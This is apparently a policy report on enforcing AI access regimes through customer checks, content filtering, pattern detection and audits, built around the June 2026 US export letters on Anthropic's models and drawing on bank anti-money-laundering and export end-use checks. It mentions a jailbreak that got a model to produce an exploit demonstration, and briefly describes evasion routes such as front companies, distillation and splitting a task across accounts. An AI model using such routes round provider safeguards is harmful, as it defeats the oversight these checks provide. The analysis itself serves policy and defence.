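# Customer checks, content filtering and audits as enforcement tools for international AI access regimes

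## What an AI access regime controls, and the tools that enforce it

An AI access regime is a set of rules on who may obtain advanced AI across borders, and on what conditions. The rules can cover the chips that AI models run on, the computing power that customers rent, the models themselves, or only the right to send a model questions and read its answers. Governments write the rules, mostly as export controls. Companies do most of the enforcing, because only the firm that sells the chip or serves the model deals with the customer. A regime's success therefore depends on whether that firm can find out who the customer is, who owns it, and what it is asking for, and on whether anybody checks that the firm looked.

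In June 2026 the US government issued an order to a company that depended on the answer to one of those questions, and the company had no way to answer it.

### The letters of June 2026

On 9 June Anthropic, a US developer of AI models, released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two share one underlying model. The company released Fable 5 to the general public with strong safeguards against misuse, and Mythos 5 with fewer safeguards to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity programme.

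Three days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter threatening civil and criminal penalties. The letter, quoted in Bloomberg's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, required the company to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". In US export law, a foreign person is roughly anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or any entity incorporated outside the US. The order therefore covered a customer in Shanghai, a Canadian engineer visiting Seattle and Anthropic's own foreign staff.

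The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by the law firm Spencer Fane. It could not reliably verify nationality in real time, and it switched both models off for everyone.

A hypothetical example shows why a hasty nationality check would not have helped much. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". If the model had 200 million users, half of them foreign persons, a check that was right 99% of the time would let through 1 million foreign persons, each a possible breach of the licence requirement, and lock out 1 million people the order did not cover. Only a complete shutdown reduced the number of foreign persons with access to zero.

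A report by Amazon researchers prompted the letter. They had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards (a "jailbreak") and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The two sides never agreed on how serious this was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, described the result as a working cyber weapon. Anthropic tested older and weaker models on the same vulnerabilities and wrote that they could all produce the same exploit demonstration. This was the company's own test of its own product, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

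Two weeks later, on 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a second letter. It exempted the organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The list named more than 100 US institutions, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The letter did not mention Fable 5. A third letter followed on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again worldwide on 1 July.

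Accounts differ on what that third letter did for Mythos 5. Anthropic wrote that Commerce had lifted the controls on both models. TechCentral's *Washington backs down on Anthropic AI export curbs*, a Reuters story, and a Congressional Research Service account summarised by MeriTalk report the same. But S&P Global (2026) calls the restriction "partially reversed", and a July article in National Law Review says Mythos was still confined to approved US institutions. The two versions are probably compatible, because the licence requirement ended for both models but access to Mythos 5, which had never been on general sale, came back only for US organisations the government had approved. Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government over its other partners at home and abroad. Washington therefore seems to have kept a say in who got Mythos 5 after the licence requirement ended.

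Each letter also imposed a different kind of check on Anthropic. Under the 12 June letter, Anthropic had to know each user's nationality. Under the 26 June letter, it only had to know whether an organisation was on a list, and nobody had to sort the organisation's employees by nationality. By 30 June, access to Fable 5 largely no longer depended on who the user was. Anthropic had trained a new filter against the reported technique, and it undertook to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for this and later models, and report malicious activity. Spencer Fane notes that the specific terms of those undertakings remain undisclosed, and that the letter gives no criteria for reinstating the licence requirement, although Commerce reserved the right to do so.

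### Why lawyers called the legal grounds new

An export licence is a government's permission to send a controlled item, or reveal controlled technology, to a particular recipient. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, decides most licence applications for goods and technology with both civilian and military uses. Published rules usually list which items need a licence. BIS can also inform a single company by private letter that a certain transaction now needs one, with immediate effect and no public consultation. Exporters call this an "is informed" letter, which is the kind Anthropic received.

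BIS had already used the same instrument on chips, for example in April 2025, when it put Nvidia's sales of the H20 chip to China under a licence requirement. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* therefore identifies the breadth of the order as what was new. Such letters also get less review than ordinary licence applications. According to S&P Global, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that they do not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary applications.

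The letter cited two legal grounds, which the law firm Mayer Brown sets out in an analysis on Mondaq. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence where it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown objects to the second ground because the letter used a provision about the intelligence services of named countries to impose a licence requirement on every foreign person.

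It is less clear whether letting someone use a model counts as an export. US law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country, a "deemed export". But someone using a model on the developer's servers sends a prompt and gets back an answer. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that such a user never sees the model's inner workings, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stated in 2016 that merely potential access to a technology does not release it. BIS had already told industry, in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote use of software in the cloud is not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS did not already have it.

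Commerce could reply by pointing to distillation, the training of one model on another's answers to copy its abilities. If a rival could rebuild much of a model from enough of its answers, access begins to look like a slow release. The Harvard essay responds with an analogy to software. Under export rules, giving a foreigner in the United States a program in machine-readable form is not a deemed export, even though a skilled person can laboriously work back from it to the human-readable source. The mere possibility of extraction has therefore not counted as a release so far. The analogy is good but not decisive, because how cheaply a model can be distilled is an empirical question whose answer could change.

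Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, was more favorable to the government and called the authority plausible. Writing on 15 June, before the letter's text was public, he distinguished three things Commerce might be controlling: the numbers that make up the model, the dangerous content it can produce, or any use of it. The published text names the models themselves and does not mention particular outputs, which is the reading he thought hardest to justify. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, a customer with staff in Canada, sued to have the order set aside (The Next Web, 2026).

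Rozenshtein's legal distinction also affects which checks a provider needs. A provider that must protect the model's weights will secure its servers and vet its staff. One that must withhold dangerous content needs a filter, and one that must deny all use to a class of people has to identify every user.

### Four points of control

A provider here is a firm that sells access. A compute provider rents out processing power from a data centre, and a model provider serves a model to customers. A regime can act at four points, and the provider's knowledge differs greatly between them.

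**Chips.** The seller of a chip knows the buyer, the quantity and the delivery address, and can record serial numbers. It sees very little after delivery. The sale does not show who runs programs on the chip, or whether the buyer has passed it on to someone barred from having it, which export officials call diversion. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls can work only where there is a physical chokepoint, with goods that inspectors can count. That seems too strong, because a company can also control access to a model on its servers. Anthropic shut off that access within hours, but it had no way to tell users apart.

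**Rented compute.** Compute is processing power, measured either in operations performed (FLOP) or in the capacity of the chips. US export rules use a measure of capacity called total processing performance. One Nvidia H100 chip scores about 15,800 on it, so a customer who rents 1,000 of them has about 15.8 million. The compute provider knows the account, the payments, and how many chips the customer uses and for how long. It does not ordinarily read the customer's programs or data, so a drug-discovery run and the training of a military model may look much alike to it. The contract also does not show who controls the company that signed it, or to whom that company sublets. But the provider keeps the hardware and can cut the customer off, which a chip seller cannot do. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) long advised that its rules did not cover providing computing capacity, but it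 departed from that position in a November 2026 rule, which WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes.

A model's **weights** are the billions of numbers that training produces. Anyone with a copy and enough compute can run the model without its developer. While the weights stay on the developer's servers, it can log which employees access them. Once a copy leaves, the developer can't see what happens to it or get it back. Some developers deliberately give up this control by releasing open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. In mid-June 2026, while the US government was holding back Fable 5, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model. The US government's own evaluators judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 had put the weights of advanced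 closed models on the US control list. The government stopped enforcing that rule within months, and the November 2026 rule formally rescinds it, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*.

**Model use.** Most customers reach a closed model through a website or an API, an interface through which their own software sends requests. The provider handles every request and answer, so it can read and store them. Anthropic, for example, requires 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5 so that it can study jailbreaks. But the provider cannot see who is sending the requests. An email address and a card number do not reveal citizenship, and a law-firm article on Mondaq notes that Anthropic has changed its privacy policy so that it may collect that information. Purpose is nearly as hard to determine, because a request to find flaws in a piece of code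 looks the same whether it comes from the code's owner or from a thief. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) points out that many customers also build their own products on top of the model. The provider's customer is then the firm that built the product, not the people who use it.

Moving controls from chips towards model use reveals more about what people do but tends to reveal less about who they are. Neither chip controls nor model-use controls reveal both, which is the main reason for combining tools.

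### The tools as one chain

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules are the tool that banks and exporters have used longest. They require a provider to establish who a customer is, who owns it and what it wants the service for, before the service starts and while it runs. A barred company rarely applies under its own name, so the provider has to trace ownership up to the ultimate parent (the company at the top of the chain) or the beneficial owner (the person who ultimately controls the customer).

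Model providers filter individual requests and answers using classifiers, smaller programs that label each one as permitted or suspect, and block the suspect ones. Pattern detection analyzes many requests or accounts together. An audit examines the provider.

| Tool | What the provider or auditor asks | Failure it should catch | What can still get past |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity check (KYC) | Who is the customer, and who owns it? | A barred buyer, or a front company for one | An approved customer who turns to misuse; a borrowed or stolen account |
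| Filtering | What is in this request or answer? | A dangerous request, whoever sends it | A jailbreak; a harmful job cut into harmless pieces |
| Pattern detection | What do these requests add up to? | Split-up attacks, distillation, accounts that work together | Activity spread thinly, or across several providers |
| Audit | Does the provider really do the other three? | Checks that exist only on paper | Whatever the auditor may not look at |

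An invented case shows how customer checks, content filtering and audits fit together. A laboratory that may not use a certain model sets up a trading company in a permitted country. The company passes the customer check if the provider asks only for a certificate of incorporation, but might fail if the provider also asks who owns the shares. If it passes, the laboratory can try to distil the model by sending hundreds of thousands of ordinary questions in mathematics and programming, none of which would trigger a content filter. Someone who looked at the whole account, and at twenty others opened the same week with questions in the same style, might well be suspicious. But the provider must have kept the records and assigned someone to read them, and it has a reason not to look closely because it earns money from every question. Only an outside auditor with access to the records can confirm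 that the provider kept and reviewed them.

Later steps also depend on earlier ones. Pattern detection works better when verified identities let the provider link accounts to one another, and a suspicious pattern is a reason to ask the customer more questions. An auditor needs written records from every earlier step.

The settlement over Fable 5 includes parts of all these tools, some more developed than others. The filter is new, and Anthropic monitors use. For outside scrutiny, government researchers tested the safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found them extraordinarily strong. They tested whether the filter works but did not establish whether Anthropic keeps its promises to detect and report. Outsiders can hardly judge that while the terms are secret.

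### Three purposes, three different checks

Access regimes serve at least three purposes, and governments often pursue more than one in the same document.

If an access regime aims to exclude rivals, enforcement depends almost entirely on knowing who the customer is. A barred military laboratory is forbidden to use the model for anything, whether planning an attack or editing a spreadsheet, so the content of its requests hardly matters. The provider has to concentrate on checking ownership and addresses and detecting front companies, and the serious mistake is to let a barred customer in.

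A regime against misuse has to check content first, because nationality is poor evidence of misuse. An American can ask for a working exploit, and nearly all of the foreigners whom the June order shut out did not want one. Identity checks are still useful, mainly for granting access. Under an arrangement called trusted access, a hospital's security team that has proved who it is can use capabilities that the provider blocks for the public.

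The letter of 12 June mixed these two purposes. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reported from the text that officials were worried about rivals: they feared that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get hold of the models. But the evidence was a jailbreak, which is a problem of misuse, and the dispute ended mostly because of a better filter. A perfect nationality check would not have stopped an American criminal from using the Amazon researchers' technique, and the filter does not stop a foreign intelligence officer from using Fable 5 to summarise documents.

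Of a regime's purposes, sharing benefits gets the least attention from people who design checks. Some regimes promise access to allies, poorer countries or the defenders of critical systems in return for conditions. Wrongly refusing an applicant is then an enforcement failure, just as a leak is, so somebody has to measure who applied, who was turned away and how long the others waited. In June, European officials complained to Semafor about depending on decisions made in Washington, and President Macron warned at the G7 summit that a country able to cut off access overnight would harm its own AI companies too. The provider must also check that partners keep to the conditions and do not pass access on, and here the regime's purposes can conflict. Semafor had earlier reported US concern that Mythos had gone to partners too close to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications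 company. A check on nationality alone would have given no reason to question that company, because it came from an allied country.

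## How banks check customers and report suspicion, and what it has achieved

Banks have been checking customers and reporting suspicion for longer than almost anyone. The US Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, along with laws Congress has since added to it, requires them to know their customers and to report large cash transactions and suspicious activity. Most other countries have similar rules, because the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, sets common standards and reviews whether countries meet them. People who design rules for AI often start from this model. The Institute for Law & AI, for example, treats the Act as a precedent for requiring AI developers to report misuse. Banking also offers decades of figures on what such checks cost and what they catch, though the figures are worse than one would expect.

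### One account, from opening to audit

Calder Parts, an invented company, resells used machine parts and wants an account at an American bank. Its director, Anna Calder, tells the bank to expect about $60,000 a month, mostly in transfers from workshops.

The bank first establishes that the company and its director exist. It takes the company's name, address and tax number, looks at the formation papers and Ms Calder's passport, and compares the names with sanctions lists. These checks are cheap. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that a small group of banks spent an average of $15 per new account on them, ranging from $5 to $44 (ABA Banking Journal, 2020). The average is equivalent to twenty minutes of a clerk's time at $45 an hour.

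Next, US rules require the bank to identify anyone who owns 25% or more of the company, plus one person who runs it. Ms Calder owns 60%. A holding company in Cyprus owns the other 40%, and two brothers each own half of it. Each brother therefore has 20% of Calder Parts, which is under the threshold, so the bank doesn't have to learn their names. The bank checks that Ms Calder is who she claims to be, but it can generally take the company's word for how the shares are split.

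A register of beneficial owners would let the bank check that answer. Congress passed a law to create one in 2021, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States, which were the great majority of those the law covered. Britain has had a public register since 2016, though for years companies filled in their own entries and nobody verified them. Some people also oppose registers on principle. Anthony (2026), a researcher at the libertarian Cato Institute who testified to a House subcommittee in May, argues that ownership reporting can expose the home addresses of human-rights activists to the governments they oppose.

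The bank then rates the account for risk. A new company with a foreign part-owner will probably get a higher rating than a dentist's practice. The rating determines how often staff review the account and how readily the monitoring software raises an alert. The bank also records the forecast of $60,000 a month to compare with later activity.

In March Ms Calder starts depositing cash. One Monday she deposits $6,000 at one branch and $5,000 at another. The bank has to add up a customer's cash deposits for the day, and because $11,000 is over the $10,000 reporting threshold, it files a currency transaction report, even if nobody suspects anything. According to the Cato Institute, the report includes the number of the driving licence or passport that the depositor showed, and a clerk can't write "known customer" instead.

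The following week she deposits $9,500 on each of four days. No day's total exceeds $10,000, so the bank files no cash report. But its software has a rule that triggers an alert for repeated deposits just below the limit. An analyst reviews the account and finds $38,000 in cash from a business that had told the bank to expect transfers.

The analyst now has to decide whether to file a suspicious activity report. According to Law360's *With Precautions, AI Can Help With Suspicious Activity Filings*, a bank must file when transactions total at least $5,000 and it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect one of four things: the money comes from crime, or the customer is trying to disguise that it does; the customer is evading a reporting rule; the transaction has no apparent lawful purpose or doesn't fit the customer, with no reasonable explanation; or somebody is using the bank to commit a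 crime.

Calder Parts fits the second ground and perhaps the third. The analyst writes up the case and sends it, usually within 30 days, to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that collects these reports. The bank is not allowed to tell Ms Calder. The report doesn't freeze her money, and the bank can keep the account open. She may well be innocent, since a parts dealer could have had four good days at a trade fair.

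The bank keeps its records for five years. Suppose the police begin to suspect Ms Calder in the third year. They search FinCEN's database, find both reports, and ask the bank for the account's history. If they suspect the two brothers instead, a search for their names may find nothing, because the bank never had to record those names.

Finally, someone independent of the compliance team tests the programme. The tester might pull fifty alerts that analysts closed without a report and judge whether the analysts were right to close them. More basically, the tester can compare the total value of payments in the bank's ledger with the total that passed through the monitoring software. If the ledger shows $100 million and the software shows $8 million, then $92 million in payments went unmonitored, however skilled the analysts are.

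### TD Bank, 2018 to 2024

According to the Department of Justice's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A.*, TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, intentionally kept 92% of its transaction volume out of its automated monitoring from 1 January 2018 to 12 April 2024. It excluded all domestic automated clearing house payments (electronic transfers typically used to pay wages and bills), most cheques and many other types of transaction.

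The software did not screen about $18.3 trillion in payments, the figure that news reports tended to lead with. Most of those payments were surely ordinary. Investigators identified a much smaller amount of laundering. Three networks moved more than $670 million through TD accounts between 2019 and 2023, and five of the bank's employees helped one of them.

TD Bank had a compliance programme, and parts of it were adequate on paper, according to the *Annual Report 2025* (2025) of IRS Criminal Investigation, the investigative arm of the US tax authority. But senior executives enforced what they called a "flat cost paradigm", which kept the programme's budget from growing each year even as the bank's profits and risks grew. Federal regulators and the bank's own internal auditors repeatedly raised concerns about the monitoring, but management did not fix it. Some employees described the bank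 as a "convenient" target for criminals. Latham & Watkins' *Landmark Bank Secrecy Act Resolution Signals Increasing Focus on Banks* (2024) reports that the authorities also found a failure to meaningfully monitor transactions involving high-risk countries.

TD Bank pleaded guilty on 10 October 2024. Its criminal penalty of about $1.8 billion combined a $1.4 billion fine with a $452 million forfeiture. Civil penalties from other agencies brought the total to roughly $3 billion, according to Legal Newsline's *TD Bank pleads guilty, faces $1.8 billion penalty for money laundering violations*. The bank also accepted three years of outside monitoring and five years of probation. Axios' *TD Bank pleads guilty in DOJ money laundering case* (2024) reports that it agreed to cap the assets of its US banks at $434 billion. The cap may have been the harshest term because it restricts future growth, while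 a bank can pay a fine out of past profits.

### What the reports yield

Most banks run the checks, and FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts 4.8 million suspicious activity reports and 21.5 million currency transaction reports in one year.

Estimates of how many of these reports anyone uses vary by source. According to the American Action Forum, the Bank Policy Institute, a trade group for large banks, surveyed its members about their activity in 2017. The banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed over 640,000 suspicious activity reports, equal to 4% of the alerts. Among banks that kept track, law enforcement followed up with questions on a median of 4% of those reports. If that rate held for all 640,000, there would have been about 25,600 inquiries, or one for every 625 alerts. For cash reports, the average follow-up rate was 0.44%.

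This undercounts use because an investigator can read a report in FinCEN's database without contacting the bank. FinCEN counted 63.9 million searches of its data in fiscal 2025. GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020) surveyed six federal law enforcement agencies, and more than 72% of their staff said they had used the reports in investigations between 2015 and 2018.

The tax authority publishes the most detailed figures. According to IRS Criminal Investigation's *Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) Metrics FY25*, 88.6% of the investigations opened in fiscal 2025 had at least one filing on the main suspect, but only 11.7% had started from a filing. The 88.6% is weak evidence that filings help investigators, because two-thirds of the investigations had a cash report on the main suspect, and people who run cash businesses such as restaurants and car washes generate these reports whether or not they cheat on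 their taxes. Judging how much the filings help investigators would require the same percentage for similar people who are not under investigation, which the agency doesn't give.

From 2023 to 2025, tax investigations that had filings on the main suspect and led to a recommendation to prosecute brought in an average of $799 million in seizures and $454 million in forfeitures. FinCEN also runs a rapid-response scheme for victims of online fraud. In fiscal 2025, victims reported losses of $362.6 million to the scheme. Its partners froze $182.2 million, and $95.5 million of that went back to the victims.

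Ronald Pol's *Anti-money laundering* (2020), the best-known attempt to weigh the policy's costs and results worldwide, concludes that it has less than 0.1% impact on criminal finances and that compliance costs more than a hundred times the amount recovered. Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021) quotes the inputs to this calculation: authorities recover about $3 billion a year out of an estimated $3 trillion in criminal funds, and banks and other businesses spend more than $300 billion on compliance.

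All three inputs are rough. Nobody can observe how much criminals earn, and Pol's abstract warns that the data are poorly validated. But large errors would not change the conclusion. If criminal funds were $1 trillion, the recovery rate would still be only 0.3%. A more serious objection is that the policy was meant to reduce crime, so recovered money may be the wrong measure. Pol answers that the people who designed the policy around 1990 never set a measure of crime reduction by which to judge it.

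### Where Cato's three numbers come from

In the American debate, three other figures have replaced Pol's. Anthony told Congress that banks spend $59 billion a year to file 28.7 million reports, which prompted only 275 tax-authority investigations. His colleagues at the Cato Institute have since used the same figures to argue against customer checks for AI. Each figure can be traced to its source, but measures something slightly different from what the comparison suggests.

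The $59 billion comes from Forrester Consulting's *True Cost Of Financial Crime Compliance Study, 2023* (2023), which was commissioned by LexisNexis Risk Solutions, a seller of compliance products. Forrester surveyed 160 managers in the United States and Canada, averaged their reported spending, and multiplied the average by the number of financial institutions in each country. But 62% of the respondents worked at firms with assets above $10 billion, and most American banks are far smaller. Forrester doesn't describe any correction for size, and without one the method assigns the costs of large banks to thousands of small ones. The total also covers all financial-crime compliance, including sanctions screening, not just compliance with the Bank Secrecy Act.

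GAO's figures suggest a smaller burden, though they cover only 11 banks. GAO's *Fighting Money Laundering with the Bank Secrecy Act* puts these banks' 2018 costs at between about $14,000 and $21 million, with a proportionally greater burden on small banks. Banking Exchange's *The Cost of AML Compliance for US Banks* reports that this was between 0.4% and 2.4% of operating expenses. Official estimates can also be too low. FinCEN once put the total cost of filing cash reports at about $54 million a year, and the American Bankers Association replied in July 2020 that this was a significant underestimate.

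The 28.7 million figure is the correct total of five kinds of report in FinCEN's table. Anthony describes them as reports that institutions file on their customers, but about 2.4 million are people's declarations of their own foreign accounts (1.8 million), ordinary businesses' reports of large cash payments, and declarations of cash crossing the border. Three-quarters of the total are automatic cash reports, which imply no suspicion, and about a sixth are suspicious activity reports.

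The figure of 275 investigations is an estimate. In *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations* (2026), Anthony explains that he lacked the total number of tax investigations for 2025 and averaged earlier years to get 2,631. Filings of any kind started 11.7% of investigations, which gives 308. The result is 275 only if 308 is also multiplied by 89.3%, the share of those cases that started from a suspicious activity report. The estimate therefore excludes cases that started from a cash report, although most of the 28.7 million reports it is compared with are cash reports. The agency's annual report gives the actual totals, 1,380 tax and 1,412 non-tax investigations. Applying the same percentages to those totals gives about 327 cases started by filings of any kind, including about 292 started by suspicious activity reports.

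The correction is small, and the system's record still looks poor. Even if one counts only suspicion reports, 292 investigations from 4.8 million reports is about one in 16,000. The larger omission is that the count covers only the tax authority's criminal investigators, who are one of 464 federal, state and local agencies that can search FinCEN's data directly. FinCEN reports that the FBI arrested 5,957 people with some tie to the filings in fiscal 2025, but does not say how many FBI cases began with a filing. Anthony rightly complains about this gap, and notes that official statistics on how often the reports lead to investigations, arrests and convictions, required by a 2020 law, are about five years overdue.

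### What defenders say the counts miss

People who have used the reports argue that counting the cases they start misses most of their value. Dennis Lormel, a former head of the FBI's financial crimes section, told American Banker's *Is there a better way to fight money laundering?* that he mainly studied them in bulk to spot emerging trends, especially in terrorism. Others say the reports help with cases already open, and some evidence supports this. In fiscal 2025, FinCEN linked filings to 47.6% of active investigations in the FBI's organised-crime drug programme, 38.8% in complex financial crime and 15.1% in international terrorism. The share across all active FBI investigations in 2023 was 15.4%, according to RegReport's summary of that year's FinCEN review (2024). Investigators also reviewed 16,172 reports in the 37 successful prosecutions that agencies nominated for FinCEN's annual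 awards, an average of about 437 per case, though award nominees are not typical.

Some of the other evidence is weak. FinCEN surveyed about 1,400 users of its database, and around 90% called the data valuable, but it warns in a footnote that low response rates may limit the usefulness of the result. The tax authority cites a 98% conviction rate in cases with filings, against 89% for the agency as a whole in 2025. If both rates were calculated the same way, the roughly 11% of cases without filings would have a conviction rate of only about 19%. It seems more likely that the agency calculated the two rates differently.

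Anthony answers the argument about open cases by saying that if records mainly help after somebody has noticed a crime, investigators could get them with a warrant. This is a reasonable point about cash reports. But a warrant goes to a particular bank, so it doesn't help an investigator who doesn't know where a suspect keeps his money. For such cases, the law lets agencies ask thousands of institutions at once, through FinCEN, whether they hold a suspect's account. In fiscal 2025, 1,065 such requests produced 64,259 positive responses. So agencies can request some of the information that standing reports provide, as long as banks have identified their customers and kept their records. This makes the case for identity checks and record-keeping stronger than the case for filing millions of reports in advance.

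The claim that these laws deter money laundering has the least evidence behind it. Global Anticorruption Blog's *Are Money Laundering Laws of Any Value?* (2025) reports that Mirko Nazzari and Peter Reuter reviewed the research on the global system and found no evidence of deterrence. *Anti-Money Laundering* (Judge and Kashyap, 2024) describes the American regime as expensive and apparently far from effective, but adds that its efficacy is hard to measure. In the TD Bank case, criminals sought out a bank with poor checks, which is evidence that controls affect where people launder money, but it tells us little about how much they launder in total.

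GAO found that law enforcement agencies usually don't track whether banks' reports were useful, which is part of the reason nobody knows more about what the reports achieved. It also means FinCEN can't tell banks which ones helped. The tax authority didn't start a feedback programme for banks until March 2025, more than fifty years after the Act.

### Over-reporting, split payments and dropped customers

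Filing an unnecessary report takes a bank little staff time, but failing to file a necessary one risks a large penalty. Johnson (2024) cites Capital One's $390 million fine in 2021 in an essay for the Institute for Justice, a law firm that campaigns against financial surveillance. Suppose an unnecessary report costs $200 and the penalty for a missed one is $1 million. Filing is then cheaper whenever the chance of being penalized for not filing is above one in 5,000, so an analyst who follows that rule will report nearly anything odd.

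According to Anthony's testimony, the most common reasons for filing are doubt about where a customer's money came from and transactions below the $10,000 limit, while terrorism accounts for 0.013% of reports and human trafficking for 0.04%. According to the Cato Institute, Congress told the Treasury in 1994 to cut cash reports by at least 30%, and by 2001 it again found that their volume was hindering law enforcement.

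The level of the threshold matters as much as the incentive. The $10,000 threshold dates from 1945, when it was worth about $180,000 in today's money, and nobody has adjusted it for inflation. In 2025 FinCEN lowered it to $200 for certain businesses near the Mexican border. One small firm expected to go from nine reports a week to 50,000. A Texas court blocked the order, and FinCEN reissued it with a higher threshold over a much wider area. Raising the general threshold, however, would leave investigators with fewer reports. In 46% of the tax authority's investigations opened in fiscal 2025, the main suspect had a cash report for less than $20,000, though the agency doesn't say how many of those cases depended on it.

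People can also avoid any fixed threshold once they know it. Ms Calder's four deposits of $9,500 looked like structuring, the splitting of payments to stay under a limit. Congress made structuring a federal crime, and banks look for it, which is why so many reports concern small, legal sums. A customer can also split deposits between banks, so that no single bank sees the pattern. To catch this, US law lets registered institutions share their suspicions, and more than 7,200 have registered. Yet only about 65,000 suspicious activity reports in fiscal 2025, or 1.4%, referred to such sharing.

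The most harmful side effect may be that banks drop whole groups of customers without reporting anyone, which bankers call de-risking. If a money-transfer shop brings a bank $2,000 a year in fees and costs $3,000 to monitor, the bank loses $1,000 a year on it however honest the owner is. The simplest remedy is to stop serving money-transfer shops. The bank then doesn't have to work out which ones launder money, but if five in every thousand do, 995 innocent shops are dropped with them. GAO found banks restricting access to higher-risk products and services to manage risk and cost. Anthony testified that some banks have left towns near the southern border because residents there make more cross-border payments and so cost more to monitor. Customers who are dropped may keep moving money through somebody who checks less.

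In April 2026, FinCEN proposed a reform that would direct more of the banks' effort to higher-risk areas. In announcing it, the bureau criticised a system that measures success "by the volume of paperwork" (quoted in Anthony).

### What carries over to AI

Much of the procedure transfers to AI. A provider can collect the same identity papers as a bank, and it will encounter the same holding companies with 20% shareholders behind them. It can also rate customers and keep records. Comparing the number of requests served with the number that went through the filter is a simple test, and TD Bank would have failed the equivalent test for transactions. The same incentives apply too. A regulator that fines providers for missed reports but never for useless ones should expect millions of useless ones. If it doesn't record from the beginning which reports helped, it will be unable to say decades later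 whether the scheme works.

Banks' dollar thresholds have no equivalent for requests to an AI model. Every payment leaves a ledger entry of known size, so the law can set a threshold of $10,000 and a computer can add up deposits and apply it. Rented computing power is fairly similar, because a provider can count chips and hours. But there is no agreed unit for the harm in a request to a model, so requests can't be added up in the same way. The wording of a request often doesn't reveal its purpose either, so the Cato Institute expects that a provider required to report "cyber-related activity" would flag every borderline case. The banks' record suggests that this prediction is right.

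Evasion is also easier with AI than with banking. A launderer normally has to bring money back into the financial system to spend it, so a bank that misses it the first time may see it again. Someone who splits a task across several AI accounts can combine the results on their own computer, and someone who runs an open-weight model needs no provider at all. Even the Cato Institute, which opposes broad customer checks for AI partly over privacy and innovation, accepts them where a developer gives a small set of partners early access to its most capable systems. The provider then has few customers and can afford to spend far more than $15 on each.

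A bank can sometimes undo a mistake. In fiscal 2025, FinCEN's partners froze half of the money that fraud victims reported to its rapid-response scheme. An AI provider can close the account of someone who should not have received a working exploit, but it cannot take back the exploit.

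## How export controls check end users, and what they have caught and missed

Export controls are the closest precedent for an AI access regime because they already cover AI chips and require sellers to find out who will use the goods and for what. But while a bank can monitor a customer for years, an exporter makes most of its checks before the goods ship. After that, it has only the buyer's word unless someone goes to inspect them.

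### One order for servers

Suppose an American firm wants to sell 500 servers to a new data-centre company in Malaysia. Each server holds eight Nvidia H100s, so the sale would include 4,000 chips and be worth on the order of $100 million.

The seller first classifies the goods by looking them up on the Commerce Control List. Each entry describes a kind of item and the destinations for which it needs a licence. The main entry for AI chips covers those with a total processing performance of 4,800 or more. The H100 has about 15,800, more than three times the threshold.

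Next the seller screens the buyer by comparing the names of the company, its directors, the shipping agent and the final recipient with the government's lists. The most important list here is the Entity List, which names foreign companies, institutes and people that BIS considers a risk to national security or foreign policy. Sales to them need a licence, which BIS often refuses. A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury adds names by majority vote but removes them only by unanimous vote, according to the government's official journal, the Federal Register (2024).

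The seller then asks the buyer to state the end use, normally in a signed document. Smugglers will sign it too, so the document is mostly useful later, as evidence that the buyer lied.

BIS also publishes a list of warning signs, or "red flags", such as a buyer who won't discuss what the goods are for, declines routine installation, or gives a freight forwarder's address as the final destination. For AI servers, electricity is an especially good test. An eight-chip H100 server draws about 10 kilowatts, so 500 of them need 5 megawatts before any cooling. A building with a 1-megawatt connection can run 100 at most, and the seller should ask where the other 400 are going. Prosecutors allege a mismatch of this kind in the largest smuggling case so far, against employees of the server maker Supermicro. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, quotes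 the prosecutors' claim that the buyer "did not have the capacity to store or use" the servers it ordered.

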